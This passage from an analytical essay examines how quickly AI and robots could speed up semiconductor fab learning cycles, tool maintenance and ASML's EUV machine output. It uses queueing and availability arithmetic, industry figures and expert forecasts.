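Some of the waste was human error. One of Bohn's informants estimated that up to a third of experimental batches got the wrong processing at some step because they needed special handling. Software that tracks every wafer should prevent most of these errors, but modern fabs are far more automated than the plants Bohn studied, so they have probably already made part of this gain. The formula applies to any process, but Bohn's exact figures are too old to use for a 2-nanometer one.

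If priority lots are fast because they are small, noise also makes their results less reliable. A fab that rushes a few wafers through in 15 days gets a result sooner, but is more likely to miss a real improvement than if it had tested more wafers. In Bohn's simulations, a plant that put three wafers on each side of the test missed a 10% improvement between 6.5% and 34% of the time. With twelve on each side, it missed the improvement between 2.5% and 22.5% of the time.

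### Choosing better experiments

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* traced gains in a fab's yield to deliberate work on improving it, rather than to production volume alone. So an AI that chose its experiments better than people do should need fewer of them.

The best-known test of this idea in chipmaking was a game that Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) built at Lam Research, a large maker of chip tools, and described in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in a layer of glass, one of the many steps in making a chip. They chose settings such as pressure, power and gas flow, and a simulator showed them a picture of the resulting hole and six measurements, all of which had to meet the target. Each recipe cost a virtual $1,000, plus $1,000 for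 each batch of recipes. A recipe picked at random had a 0.003% chance of success.

Six process engineers with doctorates and three people with no relevant experience played. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. All of them improved quickly at first, then struggled to get the last details right at the same time.

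Kanarik and colleagues then ran three versions of Bayesian optimization, a standard method in which software builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment. The software had no training and no built-in physics. Only 13 of its 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one attempt continue past the engineer's cost, and its total reached $739,000.

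Combining an engineer with an algorithm worked much better. The median cost fell to $52,000 when the best engineer did the early exploration and the most successful algorithm then made the fine adjustments. If the algorithm took over too soon, it searched without direction. If it took over too late, the engineer had already wasted money on details that the algorithm handled better.

The combination of engineers and algorithm cost half as much and used far fewer recipes, but it may have needed about as many batches. The engineers tried about four recipes per batch, and at that size $105,000 pays for 21 batches. The algorithm tried one recipe per batch, so $52,000 could pay for as many as 26. In a ramp, the number of batches matters more than the price of the wafers because each batch can take weeks.

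The algorithms lost mainly because they started with no prior knowledge, which is no longer true of AI. A 2026 language model has been trained on plasma-etching textbooks, which would give it some basis for choosing where to begin. Rerunning the game with a current model would be cheap because the wafers are virtual. The 2023 result shows how much prior knowledge helps, but until someone reruns the game, it is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

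More recent materials research suggests the same. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026), an algorithm tuned four settings for growing thin films of gallium oxide, a material for power electronics. With only four settings to tune, a person who then adjusted them one at a time almost matched the algorithm's best film after 58 runs. But the person was also testing a rule that the researchers had extracted from the algorithm's results, so the comparison doesn't show how many runs the algorithm saved.

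The strongest evidence that AI can choose experiments better than experts comes from AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. For each task, they compared it with the best attempt among 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used the experiments' computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

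If the same factor applied to learning cycles, six cycles would become two or three, as the faster ramp in the hypothetical example assumes. But there are good reasons to doubt that it would carry over directly. Models are trained on a lot of published AI research, whereas chipmakers keep their process data secret. Computer experiments are also much easier to repeat exactly than wafer runs. And as in the etching game, the result measures how much the experiments cost, not how many had to run in sequence.

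The trend matters more than the 2.3. If AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments at close to this rate, the performance of today's best engineers will soon be a poor guide to how many cycles a fab needs. The wafer noise that Bohn measured and faults that take months to develop would then become the tighter limits.

### What simulation can predict

An AI could skip some wafer runs if it could calculate their results. John Coleman's test for a simulation is whether it can predict yield accurately without wafer runs. A simulation that fell short of this would still save runs if it ruled out bad ideas.

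Simulation works best for light, and chipmakers routinely calculate how a pattern will print and adjust it in advance. It is harder to simulate what happens to the wafer afterward. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, a 2025 review, explains that detailed physical models of photoresist are slow, and that detailed models of etching require a deep understanding of the physics. Fabs therefore widely use simpler models fitted to experimental data. These models work well near the conditions in the data but may fail when a fab changes the chemistry or the shape of the transistor, which is when engineers most want a prediction.

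Neural networks have the same difficulty. *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper on predicting the shapes that etching leaves behind, cites an earlier network that predicted etch bias, the difference in size between the printed pattern and the etched one, with an average error below 15%. If the bias were 10 nanometers, a 15% error would be 1.5 nanometers, or several atoms. Predictions that accurate are useful for ruling out bad recipes, but not precise enough to choose the final one. The paper also notes that most models cover only the key settings.

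The simulator behind the etching game needed less than ten minutes per recipe on 16 processor cores, so a thousand copies could try 144,000 recipes in a day, more than any engineer could test on real wafers in a lifetime. However, it reproduced real experiments only in broad outline. The summary of a later talk on the work, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the simulator as "not precisely predictive". Kanarik and colleagues expect that any model will need fresh data close to the target, where many settings interact at once. Engineers in the game already found the right region quickly and spent most of their effort on the final adjustments, which is where today's simulators help least.

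Faults unrelated to the recipe are harder still. A simulator can calculate how an etching gas should behave, but it can't reveal that a seal in one machine has started to shed particles. With records from many similar machines, it could estimate how often this happens, but finding out which machine has the problem today requires a measurement.

Jim Shiely agrees, writing in *Manufacturing Intelligence* that no amount of simulation can replace measurements of actual wafers. His employer, Siemens EDA, sells simulation software to chipmakers, so it would have every reason to say the opposite if it were true. Shiely expects AI to use simulation to decide which experiments are worth running, and he thinks people will increasingly struggle to decide which results to trust.

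A vastly superhuman AI might get much further with the same equations and data, because it could build better models than anyone has today and would not need an engineer to approve each result. It would still depend on what the fab's instruments can measure. Shiely notes that measurement capacity can already limit how fast a fab learns. If the AI needed ten times as many measurements from each wafer to save a few months of cycles, it might first have to wait for someone to build the measuring machines.

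## Keeping tools running, and whether robots could do it

All the tools in a fab, including the measuring machines, drift, wear out and fail, sometimes in ways that show only after months of use. However well an AI understands a worn part, someone still has to open the machine, replace the part and check that the machine works again. John Coleman's doubts about humanoid robots mainly concern this work, while the modelers mostly want robots to build and staff more fabs.

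### The arithmetic of breakdowns

Tool availability is the share of time in which a machine is fit to run production wafers. In Fomenkov (2016), in *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM*, a set of slides from ASML, a machine counts as up when it is processing wafers, standing by or in use by engineers. It counts as down during both planned maintenance and breakdowns. For breakdowns alone,

availability = F ÷ (F + R)

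where F is the mean time between failures and R is the average time it takes to get the machine running again. A machine that runs for 500 hours between failures and takes 25 hours to repair is available 95% of the time. Doubling the running time or halving the repair time would raise that to almost 98%.

A tool that fails every 500 hours runs for about three weeks between failures. If a fab has 1,000 such tools, two of them fail every hour, or 48 a day. At 25 hours per repair, nearly 50 tools are down at any moment. If each repair occupies two technicians throughout, the fab needs about 100 of them on duty day and night.

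Most failures cost little because another machine of the same kind can take the wafers, but a failure at a bottleneck costs far more. A 3-nanometer process prints about 20 layers with EUV, according to SemiWiki, so a fab that makes 40,000 wafers a month needs about 27,000 exposures a day. If each EUV machine can do 1,900 a day, 14 machines are just enough. When one stops, the fab loses 7% of its output, even though nearly all its other tools still work. At $20,000 per wafer, that lost output is worth about $1.9 million a day.

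Breakdowns also make wafers wait. In the earlier queueing example, wafers took 120 days to get through a fab whose machines were busy 90% of the time, and only 15 of those days were processing. Suppose the machines were busy for 90% of the time they were fit to run, and better maintenance raises every tool's availability from 85% to 93%. If the fab starts no extra wafers, its machines are then busy for 82% of the time they are fit to run, and the cycle time falls to about 69 days. So better maintenance could speed up learning cycles much more than it raises output.

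### How EUV machines became dependable

EUV machines are the hardest tools to maintain because of how they make their light. A laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin at least 50,000 times a second. The tin gradually dirties the large mirror that collects the light, and the device that produces the droplets wears out.

ASML, which sells the machines, has reported their availability for a decade, both in its own slides and through trade articles such as *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019) and *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). High-NA machines are the newest kind, with larger optics that print finer patterns. ASML chooses which averages to publish, so the figures below are not strictly comparable.

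| Date | Machines | Availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Five early machines, each in its best four weeks | 75–85% | Fomenkov |
| Early 2018 | First model for volume production | About 40% | SemiWiki |
| End of 2018 | Same model | About 74% | SemiWiki |
| Late 2019 | Fleet average | About 75% | Cutress |
| Early 2022 | Fleet average | Just under 90% | SemiWiki |
| Early 2022 | Newest model at the time | About 93% | SemiWiki |
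| July 2026 | High-NA machines | 84% | van Gerven |

In November 2018, ASML planned to reach 88% uptime by the end of that year (Fomenkov, 2018, *EUV Source for Lithography*), but it took about three years longer. Some of the downtime in 2019 was deliberate, though, because ASML was still upgrading machines in the field. Customers who put off the upgrades got about 85%.

Most of what is known about the improvement concerns the machine's design. The droplet device lasted about 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 in 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). Replacing the collector mirror once took up to a week. By 2019 it took a little over a day, and ASML wanted the next model to need less than eight hours. Engineers used to have to take apart a big part of the machine to reach the mirror, so ASML added doors, according to a factory visitor's account on EUV Litho. The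 new model could also take on more tin without shutting down.

In 2016 a mirror lasted about three months. If each replacement takes a week, the machine loses 7% of its time to this job. The loss falls to about 1% if a replacement takes a day, and to 0.4% if it takes eight hours. A crew that worked twice as fast on the old design would have recovered only half of the lost time, whereas the redesign recovered nearly all of it.

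That is encouraging for an AI that is good at engineering but can't do physical work. It would still have to wait for test results, because confirming that a part lasts 1,000 hours means running one for six weeks. New designs also start out less reliable. ASML applied what it learned from older EUV machines to its high-NA machines, which are far more reliable than the 2018 model was at first, but it was still aiming for 90% in the last quarter of 2026 and 93% in the longer term. In February 2026 van Gerven reported that chipmakers would need another two to three years to bring the high-NA machines into volume production. If AI replaced today's tools with designs that are quicker to build, as some modelers expect, the new tools would probably break down more often in the first fabs to use them.

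### Faults that take time to appear

Burn-in means running a new part, machine or chip for a while before relying on it, so that units with hidden defects fail early. Reliability qualification tests whether the rest will last. Coleman counts both among the delays that AI can't remove.

*EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) describes such tests on a new ASML machine before its release. The laser, the droplet device and the vessel around them had run for thousands of hours. The module at the top of the machine had completed more than 50 million cycles. If one cycle corresponds to one exposure, that is about 99 days of continuous production, since the machine was designed to print 220 wafers an hour with 96 exposures each.

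Engineers can test chips much faster than they age in use, because heat speeds up many kinds of failure. The usual formula is

acceleration = e^((E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂))

where T₁ is the temperature in normal use and T₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvins, and k is a physical constant. E, the activation energy, measures how strongly heat speeds up a particular fault. For a fault with an E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C. A common test lasts 1,000 hours, or six weeks, and would then stand in for almost nine years of use.

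The result is only as accurate as the value of E. If E is really 0.3 electronvolts, the same six weeks represent about nine months. Engineers can measure E by testing at several temperatures, but only for faults they have already seen. Some faults get worse in the cold, so a hot test can miss them. Too much heat can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

Accelerated testing is less useful for the machines that make chips. Nobody can heat a whole EUV machine to 125°C, and a motor that already runs at full speed can't go through ten years of movements in a month.

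Testing many machines at once helps with some faults. If failures occur at random and a group of machines runs for a total of T hours without one, engineers can be 95% confident that the mean time between failures is at least T ÷ 3. To show that it is at least 500 hours, they need 1,500 failure-free hours, which 60 machines can accumulate in about a day instead of the two months one machine would need. But the day-long test would not reveal slow wear.

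These tests take weeks or months, which is a small part of the three to five years that fabs take now but a serious obstacle to building a new kind of fab in three months. A fab that copies an existing one can skip many of them. An owner in a hurry could also start production while some tests are still running and accept the risk.

### What people still do in a fab

In a leading fab, overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, software decides where each wafer goes next, and the machines load and process them. People mostly maintain and repair the equipment. Much of this is preventive maintenance, which means inspecting, replacing and recalibrating parts before they fail. SEMI, the industry association, said in 2026 that this work still relies heavily on manual labor and is a key constraint on fully autonomous fabs.

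Repair also involves a lot of thinking. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the work of Edison Alameda, an engineer who supports EUV machines in Arizona. He starts by reading about what went wrong overnight. When a machine is down, other engineers work on it in the fab while he studies its data remotely and coordinates the repair. Local staff solve about 95% of problems without outside help. Fast digital AI could take over most of Alameda's screen work. ASML already uses AI to predict failures and diagnose faults, but it says EUV machines still depend heavily on human expertise.

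The best-known robot for the manual part is Lam Research's Dextro, an arm on a mobile base that a technician operates. Lam says it installs replaceable parts twice as accurately as people do, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*. It also tightens the bolts that seal a vacuum chamber, a job with a 5% error rate when people do it, and cleans chamber walls without disassembling the chamber. Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* reports that it was working in several advanced fabs, but at first only on two series of Lam's own etching tools.

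Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* quotes Tim Archer, Lam's chief executive, telling investors that the robots had led to "higher equipment availability". He didn't say how much higher, and Lam sells both the robot and the tools. In The Robot Report, a Samsung executive also praised Dextro's effect on yield. Samsung is a customer, so his praise is somewhat better evidence, but he gave it as part of Lam's launch.

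GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes older kinds of chips, has used two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots to patrol the floor beneath its Singapore fab since April 2026. They read gauges and look for overheating equipment, and people fix the problems they find. *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스* ("Atlas steps out of the car factory", 최란, 2026) cites company figures showing that the robots had made more than 90,000 inspections by November, with a 99% mission success rate. *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, a humanoid that could do manual work, in early 2027.

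A 99% success rate is good for inspections but would be poor for repairs. In the fab with 48 failures a day, a robot with that rate would botch a repair about every two days. Coleman worries about such mistakes, but the 5% error rate for bolts shows that people make them too, so robots only have to be better than technicians.

Samsung is now moving toward using robots in its fabs, despite its engineer's doubts. It presented a plan for an autonomous fab with humanoids in March 2026, and in September it set up an organization to develop fab robots. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that the robots' first job is likely to be preventive maintenance.

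In a survey, 79 people from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix gave an average estimate of 8.23 years for automating preventive maintenance, and about half said ten. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* attributes the long timeline to a lack of standards, since every machine has a different layout and today's robots need to know where things are. A robot that could work wherever a technician can wouldn't need those standards, so the survey is better evidence about the robots of 2025 than about fast digital AI with capable robots.

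### What robots would add to an existing fab

Coleman compares a fab to a giant automated waffle oven with one person next to it in case something breaks. Replacing that person with a robot wouldn't increase output much.

His estimate that robots would add less than one percent to output counts only scrap and yield, not availability. If a fab's output is limited by EUV machines that are available 90% of the time, raising their availability to 95%, the level of older lithography machines, would increase output by nearly 6%. Eliminating downtime entirely would increase it by 11%, or by 19% if the fab is limited by high-NA machines, which are available 84% of the time.

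Robots would capture only part of this, because some downtime is spent pumping a machine down to a vacuum or calibrating it, and extra labor doesn't shorten either. ASML doesn't publish how much of its machines' downtime is spent waiting for a person or a part. A gain of a few percent seems plausible, which is several times Coleman's figure but still small.

Other improvements have raised the output of EUV machines more than better availability has. TSMC has over ten times as many EUV machines as in 2019 and processes over 30 times as many wafers with them, or about three times as many per machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. A rise in availability from 75% to 90% would explain only a 1.2-fold increase. TSMC attributes a doubling of each machine's daily output to changes in the light dose and the photoresist, which are made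 by process engineers rather than technicians.

So Coleman is right that robots would not transform a fab that already has enough good technicians. The main exception is cycle time, where a modest gain in tool availability could remove weeks of waiting.

### What robots would add to many new fabs

In their debate in Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee wondered why automating a fab would be so profitable if it didn't make the fab run much faster. Ajeya Cotra replied that she expected some speedup, but that the larger gain would come from building more fabs, because TSMC can't keep up with demand for AI chips. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but doubts that a shortage of workers is what prevents them from being built.

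Training technicians mostly isn't a bottleneck at today's growth rate. Suppose a technician needs two years to qualify fully. If the number of fabs grows 14% a year, the industry needs about three trainees for every ten working technicians. If the number of fabs doubles every year, the industry will need four times as many technicians in two years, so it must have three trainees for every working technician. Half of the qualified technicians would also have less than a year of experience.

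Coleman expects better training to end the shortage of technicians, which is reasonable for the first case but much less so for the second. Robots would not have this problem, since any robot could use the skills another had learned. Carl Shulman suggests an intermediate option, in which AI directs ordinary workers. Lee thinks AI could do this through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

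Lee also points out that robots need repairs, for example when an elbow motor wears out after a week. A thousand such robots would have six breakdowns an hour, three times as many as the thousand tools in the earlier example. But if another robot could replace the motor in two hours, only about 12 of the thousand would be busy with repairs at any time, which a fab could manage. Lee accepts that an AI could cope with robots that break down every week if it needed only a thousand of them. His objection is much stronger for mines, power lines and the rest of the supply chain, where he thinks the work would take tens of millions of robots.

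If cheap robot labor made tools much cheaper, fabs could also afford to keep more spares. Suppose a production line needs 100 kinds of tool and has one of each, and each tool is available 99% of the time. All 100 would be available at once only 37% of the time. With a spare for every tool, the line would have at least one of each kind available 99% of the time. Real fabs would gain far less, because they already have several tools of most kinds and keep wafers queued between them.

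Chipmakers can also arrange backup for a machine without buying a spare. Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both high-NA and older EUV machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). If a high-NA machine stops, the older ones can print those layers, provided they have the capacity.

Spare machines are least practical for EUV lithography, where breakdowns cost the most. As long as ASML can make only a limited number of EUV machines, a spare in one fab is a machine that another fab doesn't get. Robots in the fabs could repair existing machines faster, but only robots working for ASML and its suppliers could help make more of them.

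## How quickly toolmakers could supply new factories

If builders could finish a fab in three months but its tools still arrived at today's rate, the fab would stand mostly empty. On the figures used above, a fab that makes 40,000 wafers a month needs at least 14 EUV machines. In July, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 of its standard EUV machines that year. That would equip four or five such fabs if memory makers bought none, but they buy nearly half of ASML's systems by value. Twenty new fabs would need 280 machines, more than four years of output.

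In 2026 the shortage has partly been of cleanroom space rather than tools. Chipmakers have lacked room for new tools, so they have bought upgrades for the machines they already own, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with investors. Faster construction would ease that shortage. But Dylan Patel expects ASML to become the tightest constraint by 2028 or 2029, as he said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain.

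### How an EUV machine is made

Patel divides the machine into four main parts:

- The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML company in San Diego. A laser hits each droplet of tin three times, first to spread and shape it and then to make it give off EUV light.
- The optics come mainly from Zeiss. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per machine, each with many extremely thin coatings.
- The reticle stage, made in Connecticut, holds the mask, a stencil of the pattern.
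- The wafer stage, made in Europe, moves the wafer in the opposite direction to the mask while the machine prints.

Both stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, yet the machine has to print each new layer within about 3 nanometers of its intended position on the layer below. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes, and then reassembles and retests it. According to John Coleman's figures, final assembly takes only four to five of the 12 to 18 months between order and delivery. Customers spend most of the rest waiting for parts or for their turn.

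Some of the work is slow for physical reasons. Mirrors take months to make, because a slight error in the curve or a flaw in the coating spoils them, and testing a finished machine takes time too. But a slow step doesn't by itself limit how many machines come out each year:

machines in assembly = machines per year × years that each one takes

At 65 machines a year and four and a half months each, ASML has about 24 in assembly at any time. To ship 110 a year, it would need room for 41 or have to finish each one in under 12 weeks. Roger Dassen, its chief financial officer, said on the July call that the company was moving prototypes and research machines out of the bays where it builds machines for customers, and was trying to build each machine faster.

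Other shortages come from past orders. In 2025 ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, than customers turned out to want, so shipments were weak in the first half of 2026. ASML still expected to ship about 130 for the year, the same as in 2025, so it and Zeiss needed only months to recover. ASML is also about to stop making an older EUV model because it is using up the last Zeiss optics designed for that model, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

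### Patel's estimate for 2030

Patel starts from the chips in a data center that draws one gigawatt of power. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, it needs about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt of chips takes

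2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

machines working for a year. Patel says three and a half.

He thinks chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines, and that ASML could make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 in 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of yearly output, they could supply 200 gigawatts of chips a year if every one of them made AI chips. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a gigawatt a week by then, about a quarter of that.

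ASML's plans already exceed the forecast. The table's figure of 65 is lower than Patel's 70 because it leaves out the four or five high-NA machines that ASML expects to sell in 2026.

| Year | Patel in March 2026 | ASML in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 70 | About 65 |
| 2027 | About 80 | About 85 planned |
| 2028 | No figure | About 110 under study |
| 2030 | A little over 100 | No figure |

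By October ASML was looking for ways to exceed the figure for 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML could therefore reach Patel's level for 2030 two years early. If it made 110 machines a year from 2028 on, chipmakers would have 730 to 780 by the end of 2030. If it kept raising output by 30% a year, they would have 840 to 890, enough for about 240 to 250 gigawatts a year on Patel's ratio.

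Patel leaves out improvements in machine speed to keep the sum simple. Dassen said that 2027 shipments would include 30% more machines than 2026 shipments but add about 45% more wafer capacity, because the newer models print more wafers. But phones and ordinary computers will still need some of the world's EUV capacity. If AI got half of it, Patel's 200 gigawatts would become 100.

### What doubling would take

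ASML would have to make 700 machines in one year to double a stock of 700, seven times Patel's forecast for 2030. It would have to make 1,400 the next year to double the stock again. Doubling would be easier earlier, when the stock is smaller. Chipmakers should have about 340 machines at the end of 2026, so ASML would have to make 340 more to double the stock in 2027, four times the planned output.

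Under ASML's plans, the stock of machines grows by about a quarter a year through 2028, a rate that doubles it in about three years. That is slower than the modelers' yearly doubling but faster than the 14% a year that SEMI forecast for leading-edge wafers. Growth in machines and growth in wafers don't match exactly, because newer chips need more EUV layers and memory makers are using EUV more. Still, this growth makes Coleman's figure of 18.2% a year with fast digital AI look low. He would change his mind if production passed 200 machines a year within two years, and ASML is studying 110.

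Any large expansion has to begin with the suppliers. At 18 mirrors per machine, building 65 machines a year takes about 1,200 mirrors, and building 700 would take 12,600. If Zeiss needed two years to build and equip a new mirror factory, nine months to make its first mirrors there, and the machine then took another eight months to assemble and install, the first extra machine would start printing almost three and a half years after the decision to expand. If AI cut every stage to a third of that time, as Damon Binder assumes for much of manufacturing, the machine would start printing after about 14 months.

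After that wait, output could jump by a large factor, since Zeiss could build several mirror factories at once. But each factory would need special machines for polishing, coating and measuring, which someone would have to build first, perhaps using other special machines. The length of this chain, back to ordinary equipment, matters more than the time needed to make any one mirror, and there is little public information on it.

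### Why output doesn't grow faster

Patel gives two reasons, with different implications for AI. The first is that precision work is hard to speed up. Zeiss makes so few mirrors that Patel calls the work "quite artisanal", and few specialists can do it and training more is slow. The machine's supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies, counting the suppliers' own suppliers, and a shortage at any of them can hold up the rest.

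The other reason, much like Carl Shulman's, is that most of these companies have held back on expanding. They have lived through many booms and busts, and they keep telling Patel that his forecasts are too high. He thinks each company plans for somewhat less than its customer wants. If four successive companies in the supply chain each plan for 10% less, the last one builds for about 66% of the original demand. Confident customers could fix this without AI.

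Events in 2026 suggest that this doubt explains much of the low output so far. In April ASML planned to deliver at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July it had raised that to 65 and added the plans for 85 and 110, which it said it could reach in its existing cleanrooms. If ASML had been near its physical limits, it could hardly have found room for 70% more machines by rearranging those cleanrooms. When an analyst asked whether 85 was the most its suppliers could support, Dassen answered that it was the current balance between what customers wanted and what ASML had asked of its supply chain.

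ASML raised its plans as its customers grew more certain of demand. Those customers were signing long-term agreements with their own buyers, which gave them what Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, called "quite unprecedented visibility" in ASML's July video interview. In July ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028, and Dassen said it was preparing for 110 machines before customers had ordered that many.

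But part of the easy growth comes from investments that ASML and its suppliers made years ago in the parts that take longest to expand. Dassen said they were now getting the most out of that capacity. Once they use it up, further growth will need new factories. ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026. Li (2026), in *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck*, identifies the optics as the part limiting EUV output.

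The clearest sign of a real delay came in October, when Fouquet said that ASML's planned supply would fall short in both 2027 and 2028, and that the company was looking for more capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond". In July he had said that ASML had the capacity to meet demand. Customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. So even with eager buyers, ASML did not expect to add much capacity within the next year or so.

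Lack of money isn't the obstacle. ASML bought back about €1.1 billion of its own shares in the second quarter of 2026, and its customers could pay far more than they do. Patel estimates that the EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips cost $1.2 billion and the whole data center about $50 billion, so doubling the price of the machines would raise the total cost by only 2.4%. He says ASML has never raised prices faster than the machines improved, although Dassen said in July that strong demand now gave it more freedom to do so. Higher prices could pay for spare capacity at the suppliers and would give them a reason to believe the forecasts.

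It is still reasonable for ASML to be somewhat cautious. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that interest in a future order does not guarantee a sale and that ASML has to commit money well before it delivers.

Doubt can therefore explain why ASML makes 65 machines a year rather than 110, but the 2026 evidence doesn't show that anyone could make 700. At that scale, the time it takes to build mirror factories and train specialists would matter much more, and AI that could do the specialists' work would make the most difference.

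### How fast production has surged before

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, collects cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. The table converts the study's yearly growth factors into percentages and doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the surge | Doubling time during the surge |
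|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 25% | 180% | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 157% | 347% | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 32% | 91% | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 0% | 365% | 5 months |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 11% | 32% | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 0% | 70% | 16 months |

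In the cases they consider most comparable to robots, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For fighter planes, the factor rose about 2.2-fold, from 1.25 to 2.8.

Patel forecasts that output of EUV machines will rise from 70 to 100 a year over four years, or about 9% a year. A surge of the same relative size would raise that growth rate to between 53% and 140% a year, and output would pass 700 machines a year in roughly three to six years. ASML's plan to grow by 30% a year is a much smaller acceleration, close to that of the drones.

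The estimate is optimistic for lithography, which differs from most of these products. During the Second World War, governments converted car factories to make military vehicles. Those factories already had machine tools and workers who knew how to use them, but there are no idle factories that could switch to making EUV mirrors. Synthetic rubber is a better comparison, because the United States had to build that industry almost from nothing. Its growth rate looks high because output started so low, and building the industry still took four years, even with wartime urgency and ample government money. Artillery shells are far simpler than EUV machines, yet their output grew by only 70% a year.

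Denain and Rivière make a similar distinction. The part most likely to hold back humanoid robots is the precision reducer, a set of gears that trades a motor's speed for force. They think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. But they note that reducers need accuracy in micrometers and chipmaking in nanometers, and that factories can make reducers without cleanrooms. Chinese companies are also competing hard to make reducers more cheaply, whereas ASML has no competitor in EUV.

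By their figures, a robot factory can be built in six to nine months in China if money is no constraint, but similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Zeiss and ASML do most of their work in Germany and the Netherlands. If the new Eindhoven campus took two years, it would add no output before late 2028.

All of these surges relied on human engineers and workers, and Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that build robots and superintelligent management. The surges therefore can't set an upper limit on how fast production could grow with AI. They do suggest that output of some complicated products can double yearly without AI, at least where factories already exist or governments are willing to build them at any cost.

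### Ways around EUV

Chipmakers can get more from the EUV machines they already have. ASML said in July that many of its upgrades are mostly software and take little machine time. Chipmakers should have 340 EUV machines by the end of 2026. If AI found a way to print 10% more wafers on each, that would equal adding 34 machines, or half a year of ASML's output. Fast digital AI could do much of this without robots, though each improvement raises output only once.

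Chipmakers can also do without EUV. Older DUV machines can print fine patterns if they expose the same layer several times, and Chinese fabs already make 7-nanometer chips this way. Patel thinks the industry might return to 7-nanometer chips for AI if computing became valuable enough, but he doubts it would do so on a large scale.

His interviewer suggested the loss might be modest, because Nvidia's newer B100 does only about three times as many calculations per second as the 7-nanometer A100 when both use the same number format. Patel replied that large AI models run on many chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. Splitting the work among weaker chips therefore reduces performance by more than the difference in calculation speed. He cited a roughly 20-fold performance gap between two Nvidia generations, Hopper and Blackwell, on some models. But he also said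 both use the same process generation. The gap must therefore come from design and networking, and engineers could build some of those improvements into a new 7-nanometer chip.

Using DUV for the finest processes would be harder. A 3-nanometer wafer has about 70 patterned layers. If each of the 20 EUV layers took three DUV exposures instead, the wafer would need 110 DUV exposures instead of 50, along with many extra etching and cleaning steps. ASML's immersion DUV machines are also in short supply. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* calculates that ASML plans for 170 of them in 2027 and 220 in 2028. According to ASML, memory makers are switching from DUV to EUV because one EUV exposure costs them less than several DUV ones. The EUV shortage therefore limits the supply of cheap, efficient chips, and a sufficiently rich economy could partly overcome it by spending more.

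A new light source would solve only part of the problem. Brighter light lets a machine print faster, and Patel says suppliers are working to raise the present source's power from 500 watts to 1,000. Physicists can also make EUV light with particle accelerators, which need no tin. But the source is only one of the machine's four main parts, and a machine with a better source would still need mirrors as good as Zeiss's, which China's prototype lacks.

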